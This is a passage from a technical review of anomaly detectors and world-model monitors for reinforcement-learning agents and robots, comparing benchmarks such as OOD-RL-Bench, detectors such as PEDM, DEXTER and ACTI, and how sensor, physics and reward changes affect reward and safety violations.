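They then tested the monitor on a two-armed robot that a technician operated remotely to plug in cables in a data centre. The model's uncertainty classified 92.0% of runs correctly, and prediction error 87.9%. The test set contained only 16 runs, so this is weak evidence that uncertainty is the better score. The result also seems to contradict Haider and colleagues, who found that uncertainty was the poorer score. The tasks may explain the difference. In the data centre, the failures involved unusual movements, such as fumbling with a cable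 that was already plugged in, and a model's uncertainty tends to be high for movements that are rare in its training data. Haider and colleagues changed the physics beneath familiar movements, where a model's uncertainty can be low even when its predictions are wrong.

*Foresight* (2026) takes its signals from V-JEPA 2-AC, a model trained on internet video and then on robot recordings to predict internal features instead of pixels. The system does more than compare a prediction with an outcome, because it learns to recognize failures in long manipulation tasks.

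General knowledge about images and language was not an adequate substitute for a model of the crane's motion. Beddow and colleagues tested one system that describes the crane's states and commands in words and passes the description to a small language model. Its average precision was 0.47 with motion tracking and 0.24 with cameras. Another system asks a vision-language model whether a specified anomaly appears in a few video frames. It scored 0.37, but the team could test it only on the collisions, because a motor running at three-quarters speed looks normal in a short clip.

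### Using the score to choose sensors and plans

The score can also help an agent keep working when some of its sensors are faulty. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*. When the surprise is abnormally high, the agent looks for the group of sensors whose readings produce the least surprise and bases its next action on those. Seven sensors can form 127 groups, so the method uses surprise to rank the sensors instead of testing every group. During training, the team randomly hid some sensors so that the world model could cope without them.

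In a driving simulator experiment, noise, glare, jitter or delay corrupted up to five sensors. The agent that rejected sensors generally kept more of its reward than an ordinary agent or one trained with noisy images. Delays still reduced its reward, probably because an old image looks normal. At least one sensor was always left uncorrupted, but a real power failure could affect them all.

For agents with one sensor, the team used a different test. The world model reconstructs each image, and if the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent ignores the image and relies on its predicted state. When the images become acceptable again, the agent resumes using them and realigns its memory with them. Its predictions can drift from reality in the meantime, so this method is best suited to short interruptions or to a cautious response such as pulling over.

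Sensor rejection assumes that the sensor is at fault. If the warehouse robot slides on a wet floor, its camera correctly shows that it has passed the line, but the surprise is high because the world model predicted otherwise. If the robot then rejected the camera, it would rely on a prediction based on a dry floor when the camera was most useful. The experiments did not include this case because the team changed only the sensor data.

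Planning offers a way to use a monitor before anything happens. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added a novelty score to a planner that tries out sequences of actions inside a world model. The score is the reconstruction error of a network that learned from the same images as the world model, so a high score marks states where the world model may be unreliable. The planner minimizes

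L = L_goal + w · Σᵢ Lᵢ

where L_goal is the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, Lᵢ is the reconstruction error of the i-th predicted state, and w sets how strongly the planner avoids unfamiliar states.

In simulations with small training sets, this reduced the remaining distance to the goal by 7% for loose grains, 27% for a rope and 42% for a cloth. Those figures use the best of four weights for each material, and each comes from only five scenes. With a weight of 0.25 for every material, the distance still fell for all three, but by only 18% for the rope. Too large a weight can make the planner neglect the goal.

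Because the planner has no real outcome to compare with its predictions, the score would keep the warehouse robot out of an unknown loading dock but wouldn't respond to a wet floor in a familiar aisle.

### Changes too small to see

A monitor can't detect a change whose effect disappears in the world model's ordinary errors. Suppose the model's error in predicting the robot's position is random, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and a worn tyre shifts the robot 1 centimetre in the same direction at every step. If the monitor averages the errors with their signs, the average will be three standard errors above zero after about 900 steps. If it averages squared errors, which is closer to what many of these monitors do, the mean rises by only 1%, and it takes about 180,000 steps to reach the same level of evidence. Squaring takes longer because it discards the direction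 of the errors.

Averaging over many measurements can also hide a change. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026), a one-tenth-scale model car learned to drive around a track. When the researchers put socks on its rear wheels to reduce their grip, the car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20%. The average observation error barely changed, although the error in the car's turning speed showed a clear peak. Monitoring each variable separately would have exposed the change, but it also creates more chances of a false alarm.

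### Changes the model has learned

In the same study, the system raises an alarm when a prediction error is more than three standard deviations from the recent average. The alarm starts a new round of training, which updates the world model and the policy with data collected since the change. When the researchers moved the car's policy from simulation to the real track, the prediction error surged, and about 40,000 steps of further training reversed most of the increase. After the socks went on, the car learned to drive a little more slowly.

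From then on, the monitor's baseline included low grip, so taking the socks off might have raised an alarm. An adaptive robot needs this kind of adjustment, but the absence of an alarm no longer means that the machine is working properly. A warehouse robot could learn to predict the effects of its failing brakes accurately while its stopping distance remained dangerous. Comparing prediction errors with their recent average can also hide a fault, even without retraining, because slow deterioration raises the average along with the error.

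AWARE has a version of this problem because it estimates motor strength as it runs. If the world model received the estimate for a weak motor, it would predict the weak motor's movements correctly and the error would shrink. Beddow and colleagues therefore give the model the estimate from normal operation, so the fault still produces errors. Check-VLA, a robot monitor described in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), likewise checks planned actions against a separate world model whose parameters stay fixed.

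A monitor with a fixed reference, however, can keep flagging harmless changes. Beddow and colleagues expect false alarms if a mobile robot moves to different terrain. They suggest updating the reference periodically, but this brings back the risk of absorbing a fault. Even a planned update to the model can leave the monitor with an unsuitable alarm threshold. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends measuring how alarm thresholds drift from one release to the next. If an update halves the model's normal errors, an unchanged threshold becomes twice as high relative to them, and the monitor may miss faults that the better model could have revealed.

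## How well each kind of change is detected

Researchers compare monitors by making the same changes to the same simulated machines and giving every monitor the same data. In most of these tests, monitors detect observation changes more easily than transition changes. The size of the gap depends on how researchers create the changes and which normal moments they use for comparison.

### The first benchmarks

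Danesh and Fern tested RIQN, which predicts observations without using the agent's actions, on a benchmark they introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. The benchmark covers seven simulated machines, from a balancing pole to a four-legged walker. They altered each machine in eight ways, starting at a random moment in the run. Four changes affected the sensors: random noise, a dead sensor, a wrong calibration and a slow drift. The other four affected the physics: wind from the left, wind from the right, different gravity, and altered body parts or motor power. They avoided changes that made the agent fall or crash almost at once, because these are trivial to detect.

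The average AUROC over four prediction methods, including two versions of RIQN, was 0.92 to 0.96 for the sensor changes and 0.77 to 0.83 for the physics changes. The sensor changes were easier to detect on all seven machines.

Haider and colleagues later tested PEDM, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action, on the same sensor changes. It detected random noise almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on every machine. Slow drift was harder to detect on most machines, with an AUROC of only 0.57 on the balancing pole.

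### Noise that is correlated over time

To imitate faults like a smudged lens, Nasvytis and colleagues generated noise that can be correlated from one step to the next, using the formula

nₜ = φ · nₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where nₜ is the noise at step t and εₜ is a fresh random number. With φ = 0, each value is independent of the last. With φ = 0.95, each value is close to the one before. In a second version, each value resembles the one two steps earlier. The agents trained with independent noise, and at a random moment in each test run the researchers made the noise correlated without changing its size.

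In the simplest test, where the observation contained only noise, PEDM's average AUROC was 0.51, which is close to guessing. A model trained on independent noise with mean zero can do no better than predict zero. Suppose its errors are 0.8, −1.1, 0.9 and −0.7 before the change, and 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 afterwards. Only the signs differ, so the squared errors are identical and a score that treats each step separately cannot detect the change.

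Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, analyzes the last ten observations together. For each variable, such as a joint angle, it computes hundreds of statistics, including the median, the number of peaks and how strongly each value resembles earlier ones. It then uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values. Unusual cases end up alone after fewer splits and so get higher anomaly scores. DEXTER averages these scores over all variables. It uses neither a world model nor the agent's actions. In the noise-only test, its AUROC was 0.89 for the first kind of correlation and 0.83 for the second.

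A version called DEXTER+C adds up these scores with CUSUM, using their average on clean runs as the allowance. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of clean runs would exceed it. In the noise-only test, DEXTER+C raised the alarm after 19.8 steps for the first kind of correlation and 28.0 for the second. PEDM with the same rule raised no alarm in 200 steps. Adding up scores helps only if the average score rises after the change, and PEDM's apparently did not.

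PEDM did better than DEXTER on severe changes without this kind of correlation. When Nasvytis and colleagues repeated Haider and colleagues' severe transition changes on the balancing pole, PEDM had an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00 and raised cumulative alarms within three steps. DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.71, and DEXTER+C took at least 50 steps to raise an alarm. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches.

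*DEEDEE* (2025) replaces DEXTER's 794 statistics per variable with two. One is the average of the last ten values. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the rest:

similarity = c · exp(−Σᵢ (x_latest − xᵢ)² / σ²)

where c and σ are settings. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. The table gives average AUROCs for correlated noise on a balancing pole and a robot arm, over three noise levels and both kinds of correlation.

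| Where the noise enters | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observation only | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| The state itself, so it affects later steps | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

On Haider and colleagues' transition changes, DEEDEE had an average AUROC of 0.76 and DEXTER 0.79. PEDM still detected four of the five severe changes on the robot arm far better than DEEDEE, scoring at least 0.95 on each, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for DEEDEE.

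The *DEEDEE* paper doesn't settle why such simple statistics can detect correlation, and asks whether the detector just responds to the appearance of noise. That can't fully explain the correlated-noise tests, because noise was present from the start. A likelier reason is that correlation makes averages vary more. If single values have a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten independent values has a standard deviation of 0.32. With φ = 0.95 it is 0.92, so the averages stray much further from normal even though the spread of single values is unchanged.

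### The matched-time comparison

A minor change should be harder to detect than a severe one, but some of these results don't fit that pattern. On the balancing pole, DEXTER's average AUROC was 0.75 for minor transition changes, mostly of 1%, and 0.62 for severe ones. On a simulated arm that pushes objects, DEEDEE scored 0.85 for both a minor and a severe offset to the commands. These scores may partly reflect something other than how well the detectors pick up the change.

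Timing is one possible explanation. The tests compared moments after the change with earlier moments in the same run, but a detector's score can also rise or fall during a clean run. Suppose the score is 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the four steps of every clean run, and an anomaly introduced at step 3 doesn't change the scores. The "anomalous" scores, 3 and 4, are still higher than the "normal" ones, 1 and 2, which gives a perfect AUROC of 1.

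Haider and colleagues had already noticed the opposite problem. In their pole task, the machine makes an unusual movement at the start of each run and then settles down. Detectors that flag rare states therefore gave their highest scores before the anomaly began. For minor changes, several had AUROCs below 0.3, much worse than guessing.

Mittag and colleagues address this with a matched-time comparison. For each anomalous run, they make a clean run with the same random seed and compare the two runs' scores at the same time steps. In the four-step example, they would compare 3 and 4 from one run with 3 and 4 from the other, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

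One detector measures how quickly the agent's path diverges from similar paths in the training data. The correction lowered its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, while PEDM's fell only from 0.94 to 0.87. When the researchers labelled the later part of clean runs as anomalous, the first detector scored 0.81 although nothing had changed.

In a later study, Mittag and colleagues found that eight of fifteen detectors, including PEDM, could significantly distinguish these false labels on clean runs. DEXTER was not among them, so timing may not explain its odd results on the balancing pole.

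The matched-time comparison can only be used to evaluate detectors, because a robot in use has no anomaly-free run to compare against. It also doesn't isolate the direct effect of a transition change, because the two runs drift apart once the physics changes. By step 300, the agents may be in quite different places.

### OOD-RL-Bench

Mittag and colleagues released their benchmark in July 2026 with a test on LunarLander, a simulated task in which an agent lands a spacecraft. At each step, the agent receives eight numbers, including its position, speed and tilt, and either fires its left, main or right engine or does nothing. The researchers fitted eight detectors on 30 clean runs of up to 500 steps. They tested nine kinds of change in 20 runs each, with the change starting a third of the way through the run.

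The five observation changes were edits to recordings of clean runs, so the agent never acted on the corrupted data. The four transition changes were made while the agent was flying. For each change, the table lists the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC. If the mean delay is 334 steps, the detector never raised an alarm.

| Change | Type | Best detector | AUROC | Mean delay, in steps |
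|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all readings | Observation | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Observation | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled over time | Observation | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| All readings shifted and more variable | Observation | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Readings up to ten steps old | Observation | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
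| Engine repeats an earlier command | Transition | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Every movement multiplied by a constant | Transition | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| The same, introduced over 200 steps | Transition | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| The same, only when the main engine fires | Transition | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

The time-series detector computes statistics over a short window, as DEXTER does. The density estimate is a novelty score for single states.

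Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal reading from a few steps earlier. To catch 95% of the delayed moments, even PEDM would have to flag 85% of the normal ones. For the constant multiplier, the corresponding false-alarm rate was 17%.

The low score for the last change may be partly due to how the researchers labelled the data. They count every step after the change begins as anomalous, including steps when the main engine is off and the physics is normal. If the engine fired on 27% of steps, a detector that identified those steps perfectly but guessed on the others would have an AUROC of 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.64.

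PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data, and after a change its scores often rose above those of the clean twin but stayed below that threshold. The time-series detector had an average AUROC of 0.839 and raised its alarm after 49 steps. For the constant multiplier, PEDM's AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.927 against 0.899, but its delay was 297 steps against 27. An operator who needs to stop the machine quickly would probably prefer the time-series detector.

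PEDM isn't inherently slow. In the later study, Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, and its average delay was 12.5 steps, although the tasks and changes were partly different from those in the earlier study. With that threshold, it also gave false alarms at about 5% of normal steps, which would average one every two seconds for a warehouse robot that receives ten images a second.

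A cumulative-sum detector had an average AUROC of only 0.495 in OOD-RL-Bench. It wasn't the best detector even for the gradual change, which cumulative sums seem well suited to detect. The success of DEXTER+C is therefore probably due as much to the scores it adds up as to adding them up.

### Fifteen detectors in six tasks

OOD-RL-Bench's first results come from one agent in one task. Mittag and colleagues later ran a larger study, comparing fifteen detectors on LunarLander, a swinging two-part arm called Acrobot, three walking or running bodies, and a simple version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten agents for each task and repeated the whole procedure with each one. They chose the severity of every change before running any detector, so they couldn't favour a particular method.

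Their new detector, ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility), uses two models. A forward model estimates the probability of the next state from the current state and the action. A reverse model estimates the probability of the current state from the next state and the action. ACTI computes the difference

i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a)

where q_f is the forward model and q_r the reverse one. It then measures how many standard deviations i is from its clean average at that time step, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. The researchers hoped that a transition which was merely hard to predict would be hard for both models, so that the difficulty would cancel out.

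ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER. ACTI's lead was largest for the weakest changes, where its AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827. ACTI also scored transitions about 127 times faster than PEDM.

The researchers then measured what each part of the method contributed:

| Addition | Effect on AUROC | Effect on the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over 20 steps instead of using one | +0.040 | 4.0 steps later |
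| A separate clean average for each time step | +0.009 | 16.4 steps earlier |
| The agent's action | +0.010 | 6.4 steps earlier |
| The reverse model | −0.002, not significant | 2.2 steps later |
| A state-familiarity score | −0.001 | 4.7 steps later |

The first two rows come from tests at medium severity, and the others are averages over all five severity levels. The reverse model, which gave the method its name, had no measurable benefit, and the researchers recommend the version without it. Averaging over time, which is similar to a cumulative sum, produced the largest gain in AUROC.

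The state-familiarity score is meant for agents that enter unfamiliar states where their movements are still predictable. Every anomaly in the study altered the observations or the effects of actions, so the result is little evidence of whether the score would help in a case like the warehouse robot rolling into an unknown loading dock under unchanged rules.

The average of 0.958 also covers only four kinds of change. The researchers required each change to have a controllable effect that grew with its severity, and only these four did in all six tasks. Three are observation changes: random noise, readings set to zero and shifted readings. The fourth is a stuck actuator. The average therefore reflects detection of corrupted observations more than detection of changed physics.

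### Does a monitor need to know the action?

A monitor that knows the agent's action may detect transition changes only slightly better than one that doesn't, even though these changes alter what an action does. Haider and colleagues credit PEDM's strong results partly to its use of the action. When they gave the action to another prediction network, its average AUROC for severe changes rose from 0.63 to 0.68, but they did not match time steps in that comparison. Mittag and colleagues saw a gain of about 0.09 from knowing the action in an early trial that also lacked matching, but a gain of only 0.010 in the full study.

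That 0.010 comes mostly from observation changes, so the separate results for other changes are more informative. Mittag and colleagues report them for the tasks where each change met their conditions. The table compares ACTI with an otherwise identical detector that doesn't receive the action.

| Change | Task | AUROC without the action | AUROC with the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements multiplied by a constant | LunarLander | 0.803 | 0.805 |
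| Movements multiplied by a constant | Acrobot | 0.936 | 0.96 |
| The same, introduced gradually | LunarLander | 0.720 | 0.724 |
| The same, introduced gradually | Breakout | 0.809 | 0.808 |
| Movements weakened for certain actions | Acrobot | 0.622 | 0.630 |
| Movements weakened for certain actions | Breakout | 0.897 | 0.894 |
| Delayed readings | LunarLander | 0.517 | About 0.68 |
| Delayed readings | Breakout | 0.662 | 0.680 |

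Giving the model actions as well as states made little difference to how well it detected transition changes, even those that affected only certain actions. It helped most with delayed readings in LunarLander, which are an observation change. If every reading is five steps old, the readings still follow one another normally, so a model that receives only states has almost nothing to detect. Adding the actions helps because they are up to date and no longer match the movements in the delayed readings.

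Mittag and colleagues attribute the small gains to the agents' predictable behaviour. Apart from a little random variation, each agent always chose the same action in the same state, so a model that receives only the states can learn which action to expect. The researchers think the action might matter more for agents with more varied behaviour, but have not tested this.

Looking at transitions instead of single states made a much bigger difference. For multiplied movements in LunarLander, the Mahalanobis distance of the state gave an AUROC of 0.545 and the density estimate 0.602, compared with 0.803 for the transition model without the action. A monitor for transition changes therefore usually needs to model how states follow one another, but there is less reason to include the action when the policy is predictable. Still, the action is easy to record, and including it raised the alarm about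 six steps earlier in the main comparison.

The stuck engine in OOD-RL-Bench was an exception, since the density estimate detected it better than PEDM did. Mittag and colleagues warn against concluding that a density estimate can identify a broken engine. The fault quickly put the spacecraft in unusual states, and the density estimate responded to those.

### Changes to the reward

The main tests in these benchmarks include no reward changes. In a side experiment, Mittag and colleagues altered only the recorded rewards. The scores of all fifteen detectors stayed the same, because none of them uses the reward. A cumulative-sum detector that did use it had an AUROC of 0.51 for the weakest change and 0.96 for the strongest. A high average on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a monitor would detect a faulty scanner.

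### Injected noise and real sensor faults

The near-perfect scores for noise may not carry over to real sensors, because simulated readings are often exact, which makes added noise stand out. If a model's typical prediction error is 0.01, a fault that adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises that error about tenfold. If the sensor already had noise of 0.1 in normal use, the same fault would raise the error by only about 41%. Setting a reading to exactly zero is also easy to detect if that value almost never occurs in clean data.

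Real faults can be less obvious. In these tests, the changes most like real faults are slow drift, correlated noise and delay, and at least some of the leading detectors were much worse at detecting each of these than independent noise. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations omit real sensor noise, worn hardware and several faults at once. The evidence that observation changes are easy to detect therefore comes mainly from tests with sudden, large and independent errors.

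### Comparing severities

It is also hard to tell whether a noise fault and a change in physics are equally severe. OOD-RL-Bench sets the noise as a fraction of each reading's normal variation, and the physics change as a multiplier on movement. PEDM's AUROC for the physics change rose from 0.608 at a multiplier of 1.15 to 0.927 at 2.2. A benchmark's designers can therefore make transition changes look easy or hard to detect through their choice of multiplier. In the larger study, the severity levels are steps towards the greatest effect each change could have in a given task, so the third level of noise is not equivalent to the third level of a stuck actuator.

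Lost reward is a rough common measure of how large the two kinds of change are. In Danesh and Fern's tests, changes to the physics reduced the agents' average reward more than sensor changes did on all seven machines, yet the physics changes were harder to detect. Nasvytis and colleagues chose their noise levels so that agents trained with the noise lost about 1%, 25% or 50% of their reward, whether the noise entered the observation or the state. PEDM, DEXTER and DEEDEE all had lower average scores when it entered the state. The measure is imperfect because it shows how much the noise limits an agent trained with it, not how much a sudden change in the noise's correlation disrupts a trained agent.

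Both comparisons suggest that observation changes are somewhat easier to detect than transition changes, but the type of change is a poor predictor of how easy a particular change is to detect. In OOD-RL-Bench, the best detectors' AUROCs average 0.94 for observation changes and 0.84 for transition changes. Within each type, the AUROCs for the easiest and hardest changes differ by about 0.3.

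## How much each kind of change harms a trained agent

An easily detected change may do much less damage than one that is hard to detect. Researchers who make a change themselves know its cause and can measure its effect on the agent. Most have measured lost reward, and fewer have counted breaches of a safety limit. One of these measures can rise while the other falls.

### Noise in observations, actions and rewards

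Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, compared several kinds of change on HalfCheetah, the simulated running animal. They trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used model-free algorithm, and added random noise with mean zero to the observations, the actions or the rewards. Wibowo and colleagues tabulated the returns:

| Noise in | Present during | Standard deviation | Return | Compared with no noise |
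|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 5751 | – |
| Observations | Test only | 0.10 | 901 | −84% |
| Observations | Test only | 0.15 | 616 | −89% |
| Actions | Test only | 0.10 | 3790 | −34% |
| Actions | Test only | 0.15 | 3072 | −47% |
| Rewards | Training only | 0.10 | 6812 | +18% |
| Rewards | Training only | 0.15 | 6351 | +10% |

Action noise counts as a transition change, like the warehouse robot's stuck motor, because the simulator doesn't carry out exactly the command the policy issued.

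The observation change did more than twice as much damage as the transition change, but errors with the same standard deviation are not necessarily equally severe in the two cases. HalfCheetah's policy takes 17 sensor readings as input, in units such as radians and metres per second, and outputs six motor commands between −1 and 1. An error of 0.10 is 5% of a command's range, but its share of a reading's normal range depends on the reading.

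The policy can also amplify errors in its readings. Suppose it computes a command by adding all 17 readings. Independent errors of 0.10 in the readings would produce a command error of 0.10 × √17, or about 0.41, which is four times the error in the action-noise test. If the policy first multiplied each reading by 0.1, the command error would be 0.04. The gap between 901 and 3790 therefore depends partly on how strongly this policy responds to its readings.

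The reward results aren't comparable with the others because the researchers trained the agents with noise and then tested them without it. Gu and colleagues suggest that disturbances during training may improve later performance. Wibowo and colleagues draw no conclusion about statistical significance, so the gains may partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

A policy that has stopped learning and doesn't receive its reward as an input can't respond to a change in reward. If the warehouse scanner starts crediting missing parcels, a robot with such a policy drives exactly as before, and only its score changes.

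The harm also depends on how the agent was trained and how the anomalies are timed and chosen. Gu and colleagues found that observation and action noise harmed agents more if they had trained without it. On a four-legged robot, noise every 50 steps lowered the return more than the same noise every 100 steps. False readings chosen by a language model also did more harm than random ones from the same range.

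### Camera-guided agents

Wibowo and colleagues also reanalysed results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark that puts camera-guided agents in altered scenes without further training. In one set of tasks, a simulated hand manipulates objects. The table gives success rates in percent for five training methods, using the harder version of each change:

| Method | Original scene | New colours | Moving background and light | Camera moved |
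|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| SRM | 67 | 37 | 34 | 13 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |
| SVEA | 51 | 23 | 20 | 9.9 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 1.2 | 22 |

PIE-G handled new colours best, and SGQN handled a moved camera best. VRL3 had the highest success rate in the original scene but never succeeded with new colours. The figures for the original scenes are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published graphs.

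They assign the three changes to the starting state, the transitions and the observations respectively. But if the state leaves out colours and backgrounds, such as the paint on a wall, all three are observation changes, and the ranking of methods varies even within that one type.

RL-ViGen also includes a clearer transition change, in which agents trained with one robot arm must control a different one. The controller interprets commands the same way, but the new arm may move differently. With one method, PIE-G, a new background cut the return from about 436 to 305, and a different arm cut it to 103. With another method, DrQ-v2, the background did slightly more harm, cutting the return from about 461 to 48, while the arm cut it to 76. The new arm also looks different, so part of the loss may come from its appearance.

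An agent can lose much of its return in unfamiliar surroundings even when the rules of its world stay the same. When agents that had learned to drive on highways met roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels, six of the seven methods lost more than 80% of their return, although the cameras and cars worked as before.

### Changing one component at a time

In their own experiments, Wibowo and colleagues let agents keep learning after a change. They compared PPO with two other algorithms on the simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal. DQN (deep Q-network) learns the value of each action from stored experience, while A2C (advantage actor-critic), like PPO, learns from the current policy's runs. Each experiment lasted 400 episodes, or attempts to reach the goal, and one component changed after episode 250.

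The table shows the average success rate over the remaining 150 episodes, followed by a score for how well the agent adapted. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the 50 episodes before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Observation: view shifted by one cell | 44%, 0.53 | 56%, 0.58 | 76%, 0.73 |
| Transition: obstacles start to move | 80%, 0.84 | 59%, 0.45 | 46%, 0.39 |
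| Reward: new penalties and goal reward | 75%, 0.66 | 63%, 0.61 | 68%, 0.54 |
| Starting position: a different side of the grid | 55%, 0.45 | 72%, 0.72 | 59%, 0.57 |
| Policy: coarser rounding of its outputs | 87%, 0.76 | 82%, 0.74 | 81%, 0.78 |

The score runs from 0 to 1:

score = √(F · E) / [1 + (T / 150) · (1 − G) · (1 − E)]

Here E is the success rate at the end, and F is the average success rate after the change, adjusted towards the average before it. T is the number of episodes the agent needs to reach 90% success, or 150 if it never does, and G is the rise in success rate from its lowest point to the end. For DQN after the observation change, F is 0.64, E is 0.61, T is 128 and G is 0.44. The result is about 0.63 / 1.18, or 0.53.

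Among changes to observations, transitions and rewards, the observation change harmed DQN most and PPO least, while the transition change harmed PPO most and DQN least. Results varied widely between runs, and several differences between algorithms are small compared with that variation. The 90% target also puts PPO and A2C at a disadvantage, because neither averaged 90% just before the change.

Comparing success before and after the change understates the harm because the agents were still improving. PPO's success rose from 73% to 76% after the observation change, but runs without any change did better. The published averages imply that an undisturbed DQN agent would have succeeded in about 99% of the last 150 episodes.

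Wibowo and colleagues also measured the immediate effect, before the agent had learned from the new conditions. Success changed by no more than 0.02 in any case. But each value is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one episode can shift it by at most 0.02, however much the change harmed the agent. The experiment is therefore better evidence about recovery than about the immediate effect.

The reward change reduced the penalty for hitting an obstacle from the equivalent of 100,000 moves to the equivalent of 10. The agents could therefore have become more careless as they learned. The published results don't show whether this happened, because they include how often agents reached the goal but not how often they hit obstacles.

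### More reward, more violations

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) counted safety violations in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" on two tasks. In the Run task, an agent earns reward for running fast between two boundaries, and each step across a boundary or above a speed limit counts as one violation. In the Circle task, an agent earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond a safe zone, and each step outside the zone counts as one violation. The training method aimed to keep the total at or below 5.

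The researchers then corrupted the observations of the finished policies. No reading was off by more than 0.05 for cars or 0.025 for drones and ants. Some errors were random, while others were the ones that a search found would raise the agent's reward the most. Each entry gives the reward, then the cost:

| Robot and task | No errors | Random errors | Errors chosen to raise reward |
|---|---|---|---|
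| Car, Run | 561, 0.2 | 553, 16.7 | 625, 184.1 |
| Drone, Run | 346, 0.0 | 347, 20.5 | 359, 78.8 |
| Ant, Run | 703, 1.3 | 700, 2.2 | 714, 120.7 |
| Car, Circle | 447, 1.3 | 404, 29.6 | 296, 89.2 |
| Drone, Circle | 707, 4.6 | 659, 14.3 | 122, 20.0 |
| Ant, Circle | 187, 4.5 | 184, 4.9 | 232, 80.6 |

Random errors lowered the car's reward in the Run task by only 1.5% but raised its cost to more than three times the limit. An operator watching only the reward would have seen almost nothing wrong. The errors pushed the cost above 5 in four of the six cases, though not for the ants.

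The chosen errors pushed the cost above the limit every time. In the Run task, the car's training runs lasted 200 steps, so a cost of 184 means a violation on about nine steps in ten if the test runs were equally long. The reward rose along with the cost in four cases, but it fell in the Circle task for both the car and the drone, by 83% for the drone.

Errors can raise an agent's reward because the best safe policy earns the most reward only among policies that keep the expected cost within the limit. If errors make an agent earn more than that policy would, its expected cost must exceed the limit. Liu and colleagues call policies that exceed the limit and earn more than the best safe policy "tempting".

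The warehouse robot's faulty speedometer could have this effect. The robot covers 10 metres in 16 seconds at a true speed of 0.625 metres per second, instead of 20 seconds at 0.5, so it breaks the limit but earns its point sooner.

Errors that reduce reward can leave an agent safe. When Liu and colleagues searched for errors that would lower the reward as much as possible, the car's reward in the Run task fell to 497 and its cost fell to zero. The drone's reward fell from 346 to 265, and its cost was also zero. An agent that makes less progress along the track may be less likely to speed or cross a boundary.

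The amount of harm also depends on how the agent learned. Three other safe-learning algorithms exceeded the cost limit in the car's Run task under the strongest errors, but one of them kept the cost between 14 and 23 instead of 184. Adding random errors during training reduced the car's cost under random errors from 16.7 to 1.0, but left it at 184 under the chosen errors. Training with the most harmful errors kept the cost below 0.1 in both cases, but reduced the car's normal reward by about 10%, and by about 40% in the Circle task.

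In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later compromised the safety of controllers that Liu's team had released. This result supports the finding but isn't a fully independent replication.

There is less evidence on how transition changes affect safety. Gu and colleagues tested two safe-learning algorithms on a two-legged walker, adding noise either to its actions or to the safety cost the agent observed. One algorithm's performance deteriorated quickly, while the other did better with the noise than without it. But the noise was present during training, so the test doesn't show how an agent trained without noise would behave, or whether observation or transition changes would cause it to commit more violations.

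### A bound on violations

In July 2026, a paper proposed a general link between the size of a change and the risk of unsafe behaviour. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, describes the current conditions by a list of numbers called the context, which determines the transitions, rewards and safety costs. If the context moves by a distance δ, then

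P(unsafe state) ≤ α + L · δ

where α is the probability of an unsafe state under the old context and L is a constant. The bound assumes that the transition probabilities and safety costs are Lipschitz continuous in the context, which means that they never change by more than a fixed multiple of δ.

Tomashevskiy only sketches the proof. Over one step, if no event's probability can change by more than L · δ, then the probability of entering an unsafe state can't rise by more than that either. Over several steps the differences can add up, so L has to be larger.

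Suppose α is 0.01 and L is 0.2. After a shift of 0.5, the probability of an unsafe state is at most 0.11. After a shift of 5, the upper bound is 1.01, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The true probability could still be 0.01, or even zero. For example, if the warehouse robot's motors lose half their power, the transitions change a lot, but the robot becomes less likely to break its speed limit.

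The inequality allows the probability of a violation to increase with the shift but doesn't imply that it does, though Tomashevskiy writes that the result shows the probability can increase. Proving that large shifts are unsafe would require a lower bound that rises with δ. An upper bound is more useful for small shifts, where it can guarantee a low risk if L is known. The paper doesn't measure L, and its method estimates the context with a neural network, so the scale of δ is arbitrary. Doubling every number in the context would double δ and halve L.

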